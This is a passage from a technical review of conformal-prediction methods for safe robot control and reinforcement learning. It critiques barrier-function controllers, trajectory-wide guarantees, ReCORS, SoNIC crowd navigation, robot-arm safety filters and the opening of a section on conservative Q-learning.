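The robot has a rough model of its own motion that leaves out a drift, which the robot has to learn. Random noise also disturbs every step. The robot starts with no data on the drift, so engineers have to supply a small dataset that they collected safely beforehand.

At the start of each episode, the algorithm draws a drift model at random from those that fit the data so far, a technique called Thompson sampling. Some draws make an untried route look quick, and the robot goes there and finds out. Then, at each step:

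1. A planner simulates many sequences of actions with the sampled model and proposes an action.
2. The controller predicts the next state $\hat s_{t+1}$ and computes the predicted slack, $\hat b=h(\hat s_{t+1})-(1-\eta)h(s_t)$. This is the amount by which the action should meet the barrier condition.
3. It subtracts the conformal margin $\hat q_t$, which it computes from past errors in the slack.
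4. If $\hat b-\hat q_t\ge0$, the robot takes the proposed action. Otherwise it takes the nearest action within its motor limits for which the inequality holds.
5. The robot observes where it ended up. The absolute difference between the true and predicted slack is the new nonconformity score, and the adaptive rule widens or narrows the margin.

Before the next episode, the algorithm refits the drift model with the new data. The planner uses optimistic assumptions about what is uncertain, while the test in step 4 uses pessimistic ones.

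Suppose, for example, that the robot is 70 cm from the centre of the obstacle. With lengths in metres, $h=0.49-0.36=0.13$, and the next value must be at least 0.065. The planner proposes an action that the model predicts will bring the robot to 66 cm, where $h=0.0756$. This is 0.0106 above the minimum, so without a margin the controller would allow the action. With a margin of 0.03, the controller rejects the action because the predicted value must be at least 0.095, which corresponds to 67.5 cm. The robot therefore moves in by 2.5 cm instead of 4 cm. If it ends up at 66.5 cm, where $h=0.082$, the error is 0.013. This is within the margin, so the step counts as a hit and the next margin can be slightly narrower.

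The score measures the error in a single number, the slack, whatever causes that error. Earlier methods took their margin from the error bars of a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty estimate with each prediction. Those error bars covered only uncertainty about the drift. The conformal margin also covers the noise, and it works with models that have no error bars.

Using one margin for the whole room makes it wider than it needs to be near the obstacle. Because $h$ is a squared distance, a position error of 1 cm changes it about three times as much at 2 m from the centre as at 67 cm, so errors that the robot recorded far from the obstacle widen the margin.

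### What the simulations found

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on this robot, with 300 steps per episode and $\alpha=0.05$, and on a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright, with 150 steps per episode. In the pendulum task, they gave the controller a mass and a length that were each 20% too high. They tested three drift models, a Gaussian process and two approximations to it that need less computation. For each model, they ran 10 separate learning runs of 50 episodes and reported the smallest barrier value over all training episodes. The distances in the third column follow from the barrier values.

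| Drift model | Robot: smallest $h$ | Robot: smallest gap | Pendulum: smallest $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.021 ± 0.006 | 1.7 cm | 0.34 ± 0.1 |
| Random Fourier features | 0.008 ± 0.002 | 0.7 cm | 0.017 ± 0.007 |
| Quadrature Fourier features | 0.009 ± 0.003 | 0.7 cm | 0.009 ± 0.005 |

All the values of $h$ are positive, and Zhou and colleagues report no collisions. With the two approximations, though, the robot came within 1 cm of the obstacle, which is the standard deviation of the noise in each direction in a single step. Their description of the method as independent of the choice of model holds for the sign of $h$ here, but not for its size. On the pendulum, the smallest value was nearly 40 times larger with the Gaussian process than with quadrature features.

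Zhou and colleagues also removed parts of the controller. The robot hit the obstacle with the planner alone, and also with the planner and the barrier condition but no margin. The pendulum gave the same pattern. So some margin is necessary in these tasks. The comparison doesn't show that the margin has to adapt, because no version used a fixed one. They don't report how often the interval missed, which would have directly tested the 5% target.

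The 500 clean episodes are also weaker evidence than they seem, because episodes in the same run share a learned model and only the ten runs are independent. If each run had a 26% chance of at least one collision, all ten would still be clean 5% of the time.

The noise in both simulations is Gaussian with a constant spread, which strongly affects how often the robot collides. Suppose the drift model is perfect and the planner pushes the robot straight at the obstacle on every step. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise in $h$. The 95% margin is then $1.96\sigma$, and each new barrier value is half the old one plus $1.96\sigma$ plus noise. The barrier value settles around $3.9\sigma$ and fluctuates with a standard deviation of about $1.15\sigma$. A collision requires it to fall 3.4 standard deviations below that level, which happens on about one step in 3,000, although the noise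 falls outside the 95% interval on one step in 20.

That large safety factor comes from the thin tails of the Gaussian distribution, and conformal prediction doesn't guarantee it. Suppose the noise is tiny on 96% of steps, and on the other 4% a gust pushes the robot 10 cm in a random direction. A 95% margin can be too small to cover the gusts. The method then meets its target, but the robot crashes whenever a gust pushes it towards an obstacle less than 10 cm away. The simulations show that the controller works when errors are well behaved. They don't test it on gusts, on wear that changes the dynamics during a run, or on a real machine, which Zhou and colleagues leave to future work.

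### A per-step promise from a long-run average

Under the safety theorem, an action that passes the test meets the true barrier condition with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The proof is that the interval around the predicted slack contains the true slack with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and its lower end is nonnegative, so the true slack is nonnegative with at least that probability.

Zhou and colleagues support the first of these claims by citing adaptive conformal prediction, which limits only the long-run frequency of misses. Bounding the probability of a miss at a single step would require exchangeable errors, so the theorem as stated doesn't follow.

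The same three researchers made this kind of claim earlier, in *Safety-Critical Control with Uncertainty Quantification using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024). A follow-up by an overlapping group, *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), describes the adaptive guarantee as asymptotic but still derives a constraint meant to hold with probability $1-\alpha$ at each step. The guarantee does support a weaker claim, that the chance of a miss is close to $\alpha$ at a step picked at random from a long run. That claim doesn't bound the chance of a miss at a particular step, such as when a robot is about to pass an obstacle.

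Exchangeable past errors would not be enough either, because the controller chooses the action after computing the margin, which creates the selection effect described in the first section. If none of 20 candidate actions meets the barrier condition, and each has an independent 2.5% chance of passing the test by mistake, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. In practice, errors for similar actions are correlated, which reduces the effect. The mobile robot is an easy case because its true drift depends only on its position, not on the action. A bound in the 2024 paper suggests a harder case. The error in the barrier condition is at most a multiple of the error in the state, and that multiple grows with the size of the control input. A margin calibrated on small control inputs may therefore be too small for large ones.

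The long-run guarantee avoids this problem because it holds however the controller selects its actions. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (Wu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses it to prove a bound on violations. The controller requires the predicted barrier value at the next step to be at least $\hat q_t$. If the true value is negative, the prediction was off by more than $\hat q_t$, so the interval missed. Since every violation is a miss, the long-run frequency of violations is at most $\alpha$.

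The argument applies only in part to Zhou and colleagues' controller. It holds for a step that begins in a safe state, because a negative barrier value then breaks the barrier condition. But if the robot is already inside the unsafe set, with $h=-0.08$, the barrier condition requires only a next value of at least $-0.04$. Even with a margin of 0.03, the controller can aim for $-0.01$, and the step counts as a hit although the robot is still in violation. The number of misses therefore limits how many times the robot enters the unsafe set, but not how long it stays there. With a step size of 0.05, the calculation in the previous section allowed up to 17 misses in 300 steps, and a limit of 17 entries is of little use for a robot that one collision would wreck.

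### What the robot does when the margin is infinite

All these bounds depend on the infinite sets that the adaptive rule sometimes requires. When $\hat q_t$ is infinite, step 4 has no solution, and Zhou and colleagues don't specify a fallback.

Wu and colleagues replace the infinite margin with a number $M$ that no prediction error ever exceeds, and assume that the controller can always find an action whose predicted barrier value is at least $M$. This is a strong assumption. In their oscillator benchmark, the barrier function is $h=1-x^2-y^2$, and the state can reach points where $h=-1$. If we know only that true and predicted values lie between $-1$ and 1, an error could be as large as 2, so $M$ would have to be 2. No action could meet that requirement, because $h$ never exceeds 1. The assumption therefore requires an $M$ well below 1, and justifying one requires knowing how accurate the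 model is.

They also suggest a backup controller, such as emergency braking for a car or hovering for a drone. This does repair the proof, because if the backup is safe from wherever the robot is, the steps on which it takes over add no violations, whether or not they pass the test. The guarantee then holds for any learned model, provided the designers already have a controller that is safe without learning.

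Such a fallback is easier to find where each decision starts afresh. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) covers the search for a system's best setting by trying one after another. In one example, a drug company tests molecules on patients and wants few of them to cause side effects. The algorithm models the benefit and safety of untried settings, and tries only those whose estimated safety is still acceptable after subtracting a margin. It also starts with at least one setting known to be safe. When the margin becomes infinite, only the known safe settings remain, so the next trial cannot be a violation. These settings remain available whatever happened in the last trial. A moving robot has no action that is always safe, because one bad action can put it in a state from which even braking leads to a collision.

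### Counting violations instead of misses

If every violation is a miss but many misses are harmless, the robot will be more cautious than its designers specified. In one of Wu and colleagues' benchmarks, a simulated car drives in a valley with an objective that rewards speed, which pushes the car towards its safety limit. With the standard adaptive rule, the car violated the limit on 23.4% of steps when the target was 50%, on 10.5% when it was 20%, and on 6.0% when it was 10%. At these targets, the actual rate was roughly half the target, as expected if overestimates and underestimates of safety are about equally common and only overestimates do harm. At a target of 1%, the actual rate was much closer, at 0.89%.

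This car is an unfavourable case because its objective keeps it near the limit. A robot that spends most of its time on open floor will have many misses there without any violations, so its violation rate will be much further below the target.

One remedy is to count only errors in the harmful direction, as with the signed score in the previous section. The 2026 follow-up by Zhou and colleagues replaces the symmetric interval with one whose lower and upper limits depend on the state. It estimates low and high percentiles of the absolute error, adds both to the prediction, then widens the result by a conformal margin. The controller uses only the lower limit. For Gaussian errors with constant spread, this limit is 1.64 standard deviations below the prediction instead of 1.96, the same as with the signed score. When the spread varies between states, the state-dependent limits can reduce the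 margin further where predictions are accurate.

Zhang and colleagues go further and leave misses out of the update. After each trial, their rule raises the margin if the trial was a violation and lowers it if not. Since the algorithm counts the thing that the designers care about, harmless prediction errors no longer make it cautious. They also turn the long-run average into an exact limit for a run of known length. If there will be $T$ trials, the rule aims for a somewhat lower rate,

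$$\alpha'=\frac{1}{T-1}\left(T\alpha-1-\frac{1-\Delta_1}{\delta}\right),$$

where $\delta$ is the step size and $\Delta_1<1$ is the starting value of the variable that sets the margin. This leaves room for the largest overshoot that can occur, and the share of violations over the $T$ trials is then at most $\alpha$. With 50 trials, a limit of 30%, $\delta=2$ and $\Delta_1=0$, the rule aims for about 28%. With 20 trials and a limit of 10%, it aims for under 3%.

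The proof works only if $\alpha'$ is positive, which requires $T\alpha$ to be greater than 1. Zhang and colleagues state the theorem for every positive $\alpha$, but a limit of 1% over 20 trials would allow no violations. The rule can't guarantee that, because a margin that is too small is detected only when a violation occurs.

Experiments compared the conformal method with SafeOpt, an older algorithm that aims for no violations but has to assume how quickly safety can change from one setting to the next. When that assumption was wrong, SafeOpt's violation rate was above 30% for a significant part of a 50-trial run. The conformal method stayed within its 30% limit and reached 97.5% of the best possible result by trial 20, while SafeOpt levelled off at 94.5%. When the assumption was right, SafeOpt had no violations in 20 trials and reached about 83% of the best result, compared with 84.5%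 for the conformal method with a 10% limit. The conformal method is therefore most useful when engineers don't trust their assumption, since SafeOpt performs almost as well without any violations when the assumption is right.

All this assumes that we can tell whether a trial was a violation. When measurements are noisy, Zhang and colleagues count every reading below a positive threshold as a violation. They set the threshold high enough that, with a chosen probability, they count every true violation in the run.

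In medicine, a new treatment is often acceptable only if the patient does no worse than on the standard one, but nobody sees how that patient would have done otherwise. Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, estimate the unseen outcome from records of patients on the standard treatment. They put a split conformal bound around the estimate and count a violation whenever the new treatment's outcome falls short of the bound by more than a tolerance. Because the bound fails with some probability $\epsilon$, they lower the target violation rate from $\alpha$ to $(\alpha-\epsilon)/(1-\epsilon)$. With $\alpha=0.05$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the target is about 4%, and it falls to about 1% if the safety requirement involves four such estimates.

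This brings the extra caution back. In tests on a chemical reaction simulator and a dataset of film ratings, only a few of the violations that the algorithm counted were real. With a small tolerance, the algorithm often returned to the standard treatment. Avery and colleagues also state their theorem as a probability for each trial, although the result they build on limits only the average over a run. Zhou and colleagues' proof has the same gap. Avery and colleagues acknowledge that controlling the rate of violations isn't enough in most high-risk uses, including medicine.

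### Weighting misses by the harm they do

A rate treats a scratch and a wreck alike. The standard adaptive rule widens the margin by the same amount after a near miss and after a serious crash, which Wu and colleagues call severity-blindness. Their alternative adds a cost $c_t$ between 0 and 1, which is zero if the state is safe and grows with the depth of the violation:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\delta\big(\alpha-e_t(1+\beta c_t)\big).$$

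With $\beta=0$, this is the standard rule. By the same telescoping sum as before, the long-run average of $e_t(1+\beta c_t)$ equals $\alpha$. The two terms, $e_t$ and $\beta e_t c_t$, are never negative, and every violation is a miss, so the frequency of violations is at most $\alpha$ and the average cost is at most $\alpha/\beta$. A designer can therefore set the two limits separately. For the car in the valley, with $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=100$, the bound on the average cost is 0.001. The measured cost was 0.0008, compared with 0.0038 under the standard rule.

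The stronger reaction can shorten a series of safety violations. In one run on the oscillator, a change in the dynamics pushed the state out of the safe set under both rules. The cost-aware controller recovered after one violation, while the standard controller had ten over the same period.

The controller can also become too cautious after a single severe violation. Wu and colleagues use a step size of 0.01. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=100$, a violation of the maximum cost lowers $\alpha_t$ by about 1, while each hit raises it by only 0.001. If $\alpha_t$ started at 0.1, the controller would need around 900 hits after such a violation before it could use an ordinary margin again, and would depend on the backup for much of that time. The violations in their experiments were much milder, with an average cost of about 0.05.

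Wu and colleagues conclude that their rule is clearly better than the standard one, since at every target it gave fewer violations and a lower cost for a slightly worse task score. But for the same $\alpha$ the cost-aware rule is stricter by construction, and a designer who wants more caution can also just lower $\alpha$. Their results for the car allow that comparison:

| Rule | Target $\alpha$ | Steps in violation | Average cost | Task score, in thousandths (lower is better) |
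|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.1 | 5.98% | 0.0038 | −2.06 |
| Standard | 0.01 | 0.89% | 0.0002 | −1.94 |
| Cost-aware | 0.3 | 3.29% | 0.0024 | −1.92 |
| Cost-aware | 0.1 | 1.53% | 0.0008 | −1.91 |

The standard rule with a 1% target beats both cost-aware settings in the table on all three measures. These figures come from one random seed on one benchmark, which is too little evidence to decide which rule is better. But they suggest that much of the reported improvement comes from a wider margin, which the standard rule can also provide.

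## Can the guarantee cover a whole episode?

The controllers in the previous section are designed to keep misses to about 5% of steps. If each step had an independent 5% chance of a miss, only about two in ten million 300-step episodes would have no misses ($0.95^{300}\approx 2\times10^{-7}$). Real misses tend to cluster, so episodes without a miss are usually more common than that. But the same per-step miss rate can occur with very different per-episode rates, as in the first section's table.

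In this section, a constraint violation is an episode in which the agent enters an unsafe state at any step.

### Splitting the error rate between steps

The simplest remedy is Boole's inequality from the first section, also called the union bound. To cover all 300 steps with 95% probability, engineers can give each step an error rate of $0.05/300=1/6000$.

A finite conformal set at that level requires at least 5,999 scores. The steps of one episode are not exchangeable, so the scores for step 120 must come from step 120 of 5,999 separate episodes. Those episodes contain about 1.8 million steps in total. The margin at each step is then the largest error the engineers recorded at that step.

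If misses at different steps were independent, the union bound would be only slightly conservative, because the chance of at least one miss would be 4.9%, just under the 5% allowed. But errors usually cluster in the same episodes. A robot with a slipping wheel goes wrong at many steps in a row, and the union bound counts each of them as a separate risk. The true coverage is then well above 95%, and the margins are wider than they need to be.

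### One score per trajectory

Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, treat the whole trajectory as one observation. Steps within a trajectory depend on each other, but trajectories that engineers record independently under the same conditions are exchangeable. If $R_t$ is the forecast error at step $t$, the score of a trajectory is

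$$R=\max(w_1R_1,\ \dots,\ w_TR_T),$$

where the weights $w_t$ are positive and add up to 1. Split conformal prediction on these scores gives a threshold $C$, and with 95% probability a new trajectory has $R\le C$. This means that its error is at most $C/w_t$ at every step simultaneously. There is no error rate to divide between the steps, so 19 calibration trajectories are enough for a finite set, however long the trajectories are.

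The weights account for forecasts becoming less accurate further into the future. Suppose the errors at three successive steps are typically 5, 10 and 20 cm. With equal weights, the last step would determine the score, and the margin would be about 20 cm at all three steps. With weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, the steps contribute equally, and a threshold of 20/7 cm gives margins of 5, 10 and 20 cm.

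Cleaveland and colleagues choose the weights that minimise the 95th percentile of $R$ on a set of trajectories separate from the calibration data. Weights fitted to the calibration data would suit those data better than new data, so the scores would no longer be exchangeable.

They compared the two approaches on forecasts of simulated pedestrians, 20 steps (2.5 seconds) ahead, with a target of 95%. They used 50 trajectories to choose the weights and 596 to calibrate. Over 100 random splits of the data, the trajectory score covered 95.6% of new trajectories on average, while the union bound covered 99.5%. On altitude forecasts for a simulated fighter jet, the figures were 95.3% and 99.3%. The trajectory score also gave smaller regions in both cases, especially for the pedestrians, whose errors had longer tails. With about 600 calibration trajectories and a per-step error rate of 1/400, the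 union bound has to use the largest recorded error at each step, which can be very large when the tails are long.

The guarantee covers a single forecast. A robot that makes a new 20-step forecast every 20 steps makes 15 forecasts in a 300-step episode. If each forecast has an independent 5% chance of a miss, only 46% of episodes have no misses. The designers could split the 5% between the 15 forecasts, which would use the union bound again, in a milder form. Each forecast would then have an error rate of 1/300 and need 299 calibration trajectories.

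### Checking a policy before it runs

Ma and colleagues avoid the repeated forecasts by predicting the whole episode from its first state. Their method, ReCORS, trains a policy and then checks it as follows:

1. A neural network $\hat f$ learns to predict the next state from the current state and action.
2. From a starting state $s_0$, the program applies the policy to get an action, uses $\hat f$ to predict the next state, applies the policy to that predicted state, and so on for $K$ steps.
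3. The program compares such forecasts with real episodes from the same starting states. Conformal prediction turns the errors into a margin $\eta_t$ for each step, using either the union bound or the trajectory score.
4. For a new starting state, the program draws a region of size $\eta_t$ around each predicted state. If no region overlaps the unsafe set, the starting state passes.

The last step is a form of reachability analysis, which means working out every state a system could reach. Many reachability methods push a set of states through the model one step at a time. ReCORS doesn't have to, because $\eta_t$ already measures how far a real episode has drifted from its forecast after $t$ steps. When the safety limits apply to one variable at a time, the program only has to check whether an interval crosses a limit.

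The designers also want to know how often a random episode is safe, and they don't know the distribution of starting states. Ma and colleagues therefore draw $N$ starting states at random and count the number $|V|$ that pass. Their theorem combines this count with Hoeffding's inequality:

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{whole episode safe})\ \ge\ \left(\frac{|V|}{N}-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}\right)(1-\alpha)(1-\delta).$$

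Here $\alpha$ is the chance that an episode leaves its regions, and $\delta$ is the chance that the sample of starting states is misleading. In the experiments, $N=2{,}000$, $\alpha=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$. Even if all 2,000 starting states pass, the bound is $0.97\times0.9\times0.95\approx0.83$, so these settings cannot rule out violations in one episode out of six. A higher bound requires a smaller $\alpha$, and so wider regions.

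The theorem also requires coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ for every fixed starting state, but ordinary conformal prediction guarantees this coverage only on average over starting states. No method can guarantee the conditional version in general. Suppose half of the starting states pass and the average miss rate is 10%. All the misses could come from the half that passed, where the miss rate would be 20%. The guaranteed share of safe episodes would then be $0.5\times0.8=40\%$, while multiplying the averages gives $0.5\times0.9=45\%$. Subtracting $\alpha$ from the share that passes, instead of multiplying that share by $1-\alpha$, corrects the error. The two formulas give almost the same result when nearly all starting states pass.

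### Training a policy that passes the check

A policy trained with ordinary reinforcement learning may fail the check even if it is safe, because its behaviour is hard to forecast. Ma and colleagues therefore include the check in training. This requires a loss function that changes smoothly with the policy, but a conformal threshold doesn't change smoothly because it is one item from a sorted list.

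They replace it during training with a second neural network that predicts the margin for each state and action. Its loss penalises large regions and coverage below $1-\alpha$. A separate safety loss is computed at the worst point in any region over the first $K$ steps, and pushes the policy to move that point further inside the safe set. Another term is meant to reward policies that become safer between the first step and the last, but it is printed with the wrong sign, presumably by mistake. Training starts with a small $K$ and lengthens it when the policy passes the check, or after a fixed number of rounds. A standard actor-critic algorithm raises the reward at the same time.

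A separate adjustment to the model $\hat f$ gives more weight to errors in the variables that the safety limits depend on. In the CartPole task, a cart must keep a pole within 0.2 radians of vertical while staying within 2.4 m of the centre. If we write each limit as two one-sided constraints, the formula gives the angle a weight of 36, the position 2, and each of the two velocities 1. The adjustment improved verified safety in both tasks where Ma and colleagues tested it.

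Ma and colleagues use the networks' margins only for training. For the final check, they calculate new margins from 1,000 trajectories by ordinary conformal prediction. With that many trajectories and $\alpha=0.1$, the union bound gives finite margins for at most 100 steps.

ReCORS doesn't protect the agent while it learns. The first data come from random actions, and later data come from policies that have not yet passed the check. All the experiments took place in simulation.

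### What the experiments found

Ma and colleagues compared ReCORS with five existing methods in seven settings. Four of these methods (PPO-Lagrangian, PCPO, CRPO and P3O) limit expected cumulative cost, and the fifth, RESPO, estimates which states will lead to a violation.

| Setting | Unsafe if | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | the pole tilts or the cart strays too far | ReCORS verified for at least 50 steps, no other method usefully beyond 20 |
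| Lane following | the car is over 0.7 m off centre or 45° off course | ReCORS has the best verified safety |
| Drone in 2D | it leaves the area, tilts too far or nears an obstacle | RESPO and CRPO verified for similarly long, but the drone barely moves |
| Drone in 3D | as in 2D | the same |
| Drone in 2D, moving obstacles | it is within 0.5 m of an obstacle | only RESPO competes on verified safety, again by staying in place |
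| CarGoal | the car enters a hazard or hits a fragile object | ReCORS has the best verified safety |
| HalfCheetah | a running robot exceeds a speed limit | PPO-Lagrangian and CRPO earn more reward but have worse verified safety |

The motionless drones were verifiably safe but never did what the task required, so a safety figure means little without the reward. ReCORS earned much more reward in those settings. In other settings it sometimes earned less than other methods, but every method that earned more was much less safe.

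A CartPole step lasts 0.05 seconds, so ReCORS's verified horizon of 50 steps covers only 2.5 seconds of balancing, and the other methods managed one second. The horizon is limited because the forecast runs from the first state without correction, so its errors build up. The real policy sees the real state at every step and can correct itself, so it may stay safe for much longer than anyone can verify. Ma and colleagues also measured the share of steps in violation over longer runs. ReCORS had very few violations, and was either far better than the other methods or about as good as the best of them. This measure matters for a fair comparison because a short verified horizon can mean that a policy is dangerous or just that it is hard to forecast, and only ReCORS trains its policy to be predictable.

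The trajectory score did not help much here. In most settings, it gave nearly the same result as the union bound, and for one of the 2D drones the union bound did better. Ma and colleagues attribute this to similar margins at all steps, which made the best weights nearly equal. That can't fully explain the result, because the trajectory score avoids dividing $\alpha$ between the steps even with equal weights. The two bounds should nearly agree if misses at different steps are close to independent, or if the regions are so far from the safety limits that their exact size doesn't matter.

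### Which policy produced the calibration data?

The margins apply only to the policy that produced the episodes used to calculate them. A different policy visits different states, where $\hat f$ may be less accurate. Training makes this worse, since the safety loss can select a policy that looks safe only because the model is wrong.

During training, ReCORS collects new trajectories with the latest policy each round, so the model and the margins stay roughly up to date with the policy. For the final guarantee, the engineers must freeze the policy and then record fresh calibration episodes with it. Since the policy can't change in response to those episodes, the selection effect disappears. Ma and colleagues don't explicitly say which policy produced their 1,000 calibration trajectories. If it was an earlier one, the theorem doesn't apply to the policy they tested. Any later update to the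 policy would also require recalibration.

If engineers have already run the final policy for 1,000 full episodes, they can count the violations directly. If there are none and the episodes are independent, an exact calculation gives 95% confidence that the chance of a violation in an episode is below 0.3%. The best possible ReCORS guarantee with the published settings allows 17%.

So the conformal regions are a poor way to estimate a single overall failure rate, but they have uses that a count of failures doesn't. An operator can use them to check each starting state before the robot moves, and refuse to start from one that fails. Engineers can use them to check a stricter limit, such as 0.15 radians for the pole, without running new episodes. They also provide the training signal that made the policies verifiable.

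### Uncertainty sets as a training signal

Designers who give up the episode-wide guarantee can use the sets much more simply during training. *SoNIC* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trains a robot to cross a crowd. A forecasting model predicts where each pedestrian will be over the next five steps, and an adaptive conformal rule puts a circle around each prediction. The rule adjusts the radius directly. With a step size of 0.1 and a target miss rate of 10%, it adds 9 cm to the radius after a miss and subtracts 1 cm after a hit. The robot runs three copies of the rule with different step sizes and tends to use whichever has done best recently.

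The policy observes the radii, so it can keep further away from people who are hard to predict. The radii also define a cost, which is how far the robot intrudes into a 25 cm buffer around a pedestrian or into the circles for the next two steps. Training limits the average total intrusion to about 16 cm per episode by raising the weight on this cost while the average is over the limit and lowering it while the average is under.

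Limiting intrusions is more useful than limiting collisions directly because an intrusion gives feedback at the step where the robot gets too close. A collision happens at most once, at the end of an episode, and provides little information about which earlier action caused it.

Yao and colleagues tested this in a simulator with 20 pedestrians in a 12 m by 12 m area. They trained each of their own variants three times and ran 1,250 test episodes. In a second test, they let a fifth of the pedestrians walk at up to 2 m/s, which is a third faster than any pedestrian walked in training.

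| Method | Episodes with a collision | With rushing pedestrians | Average time to goal (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdNav++, an earlier method | 13.2% | 28.1% | 14.1 |
| Retuned learner, no conformal radii | 7.3% | 25.8% | 12.9 |
| Radii as observation only | 5.9% | 23.0% | 13.4 |
| Radii as observation, fixed penalty for intrusion | 5.1% | 19.5% | 13.5 |
| Radii as observation, limit on collision rate | 5.7% | 17.3% | 19.9 |
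| SoNIC (radii as observation, limit on intrusion) | 2.9% | 12.8% | 17.5 |

Yao and colleagues emphasise that SoNIC had 4.5 times fewer collisions than CrowdNav++. More than half of that reduction came from retuning the learner, which lowered the collision rate from 13.2% to 7.3% before conformal prediction was added. The limit on intrusion then clearly reduced collisions further, though the robot took about a third longer to reach its goal than with the retuned learner alone. It's harder to tell how much the conformal radii contributed, because no variant combined that limit with fixed-size circles.

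No theorem bounds the 2.9%. The constraint limits average intrusion, the first of the three requirements in the first section, and the adaptive rule controls only how often pedestrians fall outside their circles in the long run. When the pedestrians sped up, the circles widened as intended, but the collision rate still more than quadrupled.

Yao and colleagues also ran the policy, without further training, on a small wheeled robot on an outdoor terrace. They describe runs in which the robot gave way to a walker and reached its goal through a dense crowd, but they report no success or collision rates. Some runs failed because the laser scanner or the detection software missed a person, and the circles around predicted positions can't protect people the robot hasn't detected.

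The simulated pedestrians ignore the robot, but real ones may step aside or hesitate, so the forecast errors depend on the robot's plan. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by alternating between planning a path and recalibrating on simulated people who react to that path. This fixes the mismatch only to the extent that the simulated people behave like real ones.

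### Uncertainty sets as a trigger for a fallback

Engineers can also leave training unchanged and add the sets afterwards. In a predictive safety filter, a separate program checks each action the trained policy proposes against the predicted regions and replaces the action if it looks unsafe. Yao and colleagues object that such a filter doesn't improve the policy's decisions, which may still be poor in complex scenes. The filter's advantage is that it works with a policy someone else has already trained.

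Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested a filter of this type on a real robot arm. The arm holds an opaque bottle, which may be empty or full of rice, and must not spill more than five grains. Its policy, which they deliberately trained to pour, proposes 16 short movements at a time. The filter uses a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images into a compact state and predicts how that state will change. The model estimates the highest chance of a spill during the proposed movements. If the estimate is below a threshold, the arm carries out the first eight movements and plans again. Otherwise it stops moving.

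To set the threshold, Kim and colleagues let the arm spill rice 50 times and recorded the model's estimate just before each spill. They wanted the filter to let through at most 12% of the movements that cause spills, so the conformal rule set the threshold at the sixth-lowest of the 50 estimates. For a model that used only the camera, the threshold was 0.02, because the model had often estimated that a spill was very unlikely. For a model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper, it was 0.24.

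This guarantee covers a whole episode, and 50 calibration episodes are enough, because each episode has at most one spill and contributes one score. It applies only to episodes in which the arm would otherwise spill, so if half the bottles are empty, the overall spill rate should be about 6%. It also requires new spills to be exchangeable with the calibration ones.

Kim and colleagues then ran each filter 50 times with a full bottle and 50 times with an empty one:

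| Model | Spilled from a full bottle | Poured from an empty bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

Both spill rates are close to the 12% target, and with 50 trials the difference could easily be due to chance. But the guarantee doesn't limit how often the filter stops harmless pours. The camera-only filter stopped the arm from pouring from an empty bottle 82% of the time, almost as often as it stopped a real spill. A filter that stopped 86% of episodes at random would have performed nearly as well. Calibration made a bad predictor safe by stopping almost everything, and the filter became useful only with a better sensor.

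The calibration data are also a problem because they consist entirely of failures. A robot can spill rice 50 times without much harm, but collecting 50 collisions with pedestrians would be unacceptable, so a mobile robot's failures would have to come from a simulator.

A trigger also needs a fallback that works. Stopping is enough for a bottle, but in another of Kim and colleagues' experiments, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift the pan before it overheated. The fallback was a learned policy. When this policy was learned from a world model trained only on ordinary camera images, which show little about temperature, the arm left the pan on the heat in 17 of 20 trials. Changing the threshold couldn't have fixed this, because the arm didn't lift the pan even when the filter intervened. Kim and colleagues then trained the world model to predict infrared images as well,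 still using only ordinary camera images as input. With the fallback learned from this model, the arm lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

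## How does an importance-weighted actor-critic learn cautiously from fixed data?

The conformal methods all rely on errors measured while the robot is running. In offline learning, the robot doesn't run until learning is over, so any caution has to come from the dataset.

The first section did this for two actions by comparing Hoeffding bounds, which require a count of how often the agent has tried each action. A robot whose position and speed vary continuously almost never visits the same state twice, so nearly every count is 0 or 1. The agent instead fits a function, usually a neural network, that estimates the values of unseen states and actions from similar ones. It is hard to lower its estimates where data are scarce without lowering them everywhere.

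All the algorithms in this section maximise reward, with no cost function and therefore no constraint. "Conservative" here describes their reward estimates, not how far the robot stays from obstacles.

### Penalising unfamiliar actions

At each recorded step, an ordinary critic fits its estimate to a target, which is the reward plus the discounted estimate at the next state. The target uses the next action that the actor's policy would pick. If that action never appears in the data, its estimated value is a guess, and the actor tends to pick actions whose values are overestimated.

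Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the critic's objective. Their method, CQL, minimises

$$\kappa\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal D}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big],$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the dataset, $y$ is the target and $\kappa$ is the weight on the penalty. The first term lowers the estimates for actions that the policy $\pi$ would take and raises them for actions in the data. If the policy takes the same actions as the data, the two parts cancel.

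In a problem with a single decision, the minimum has a simple form. Let $\hat r(a)$ be the mean observed reward of action $a$ and $\pi_b(a)$ its share of the data. Then

$$Q(a)=\hat r(a)-\kappa\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_b(a)}-1\right).$$

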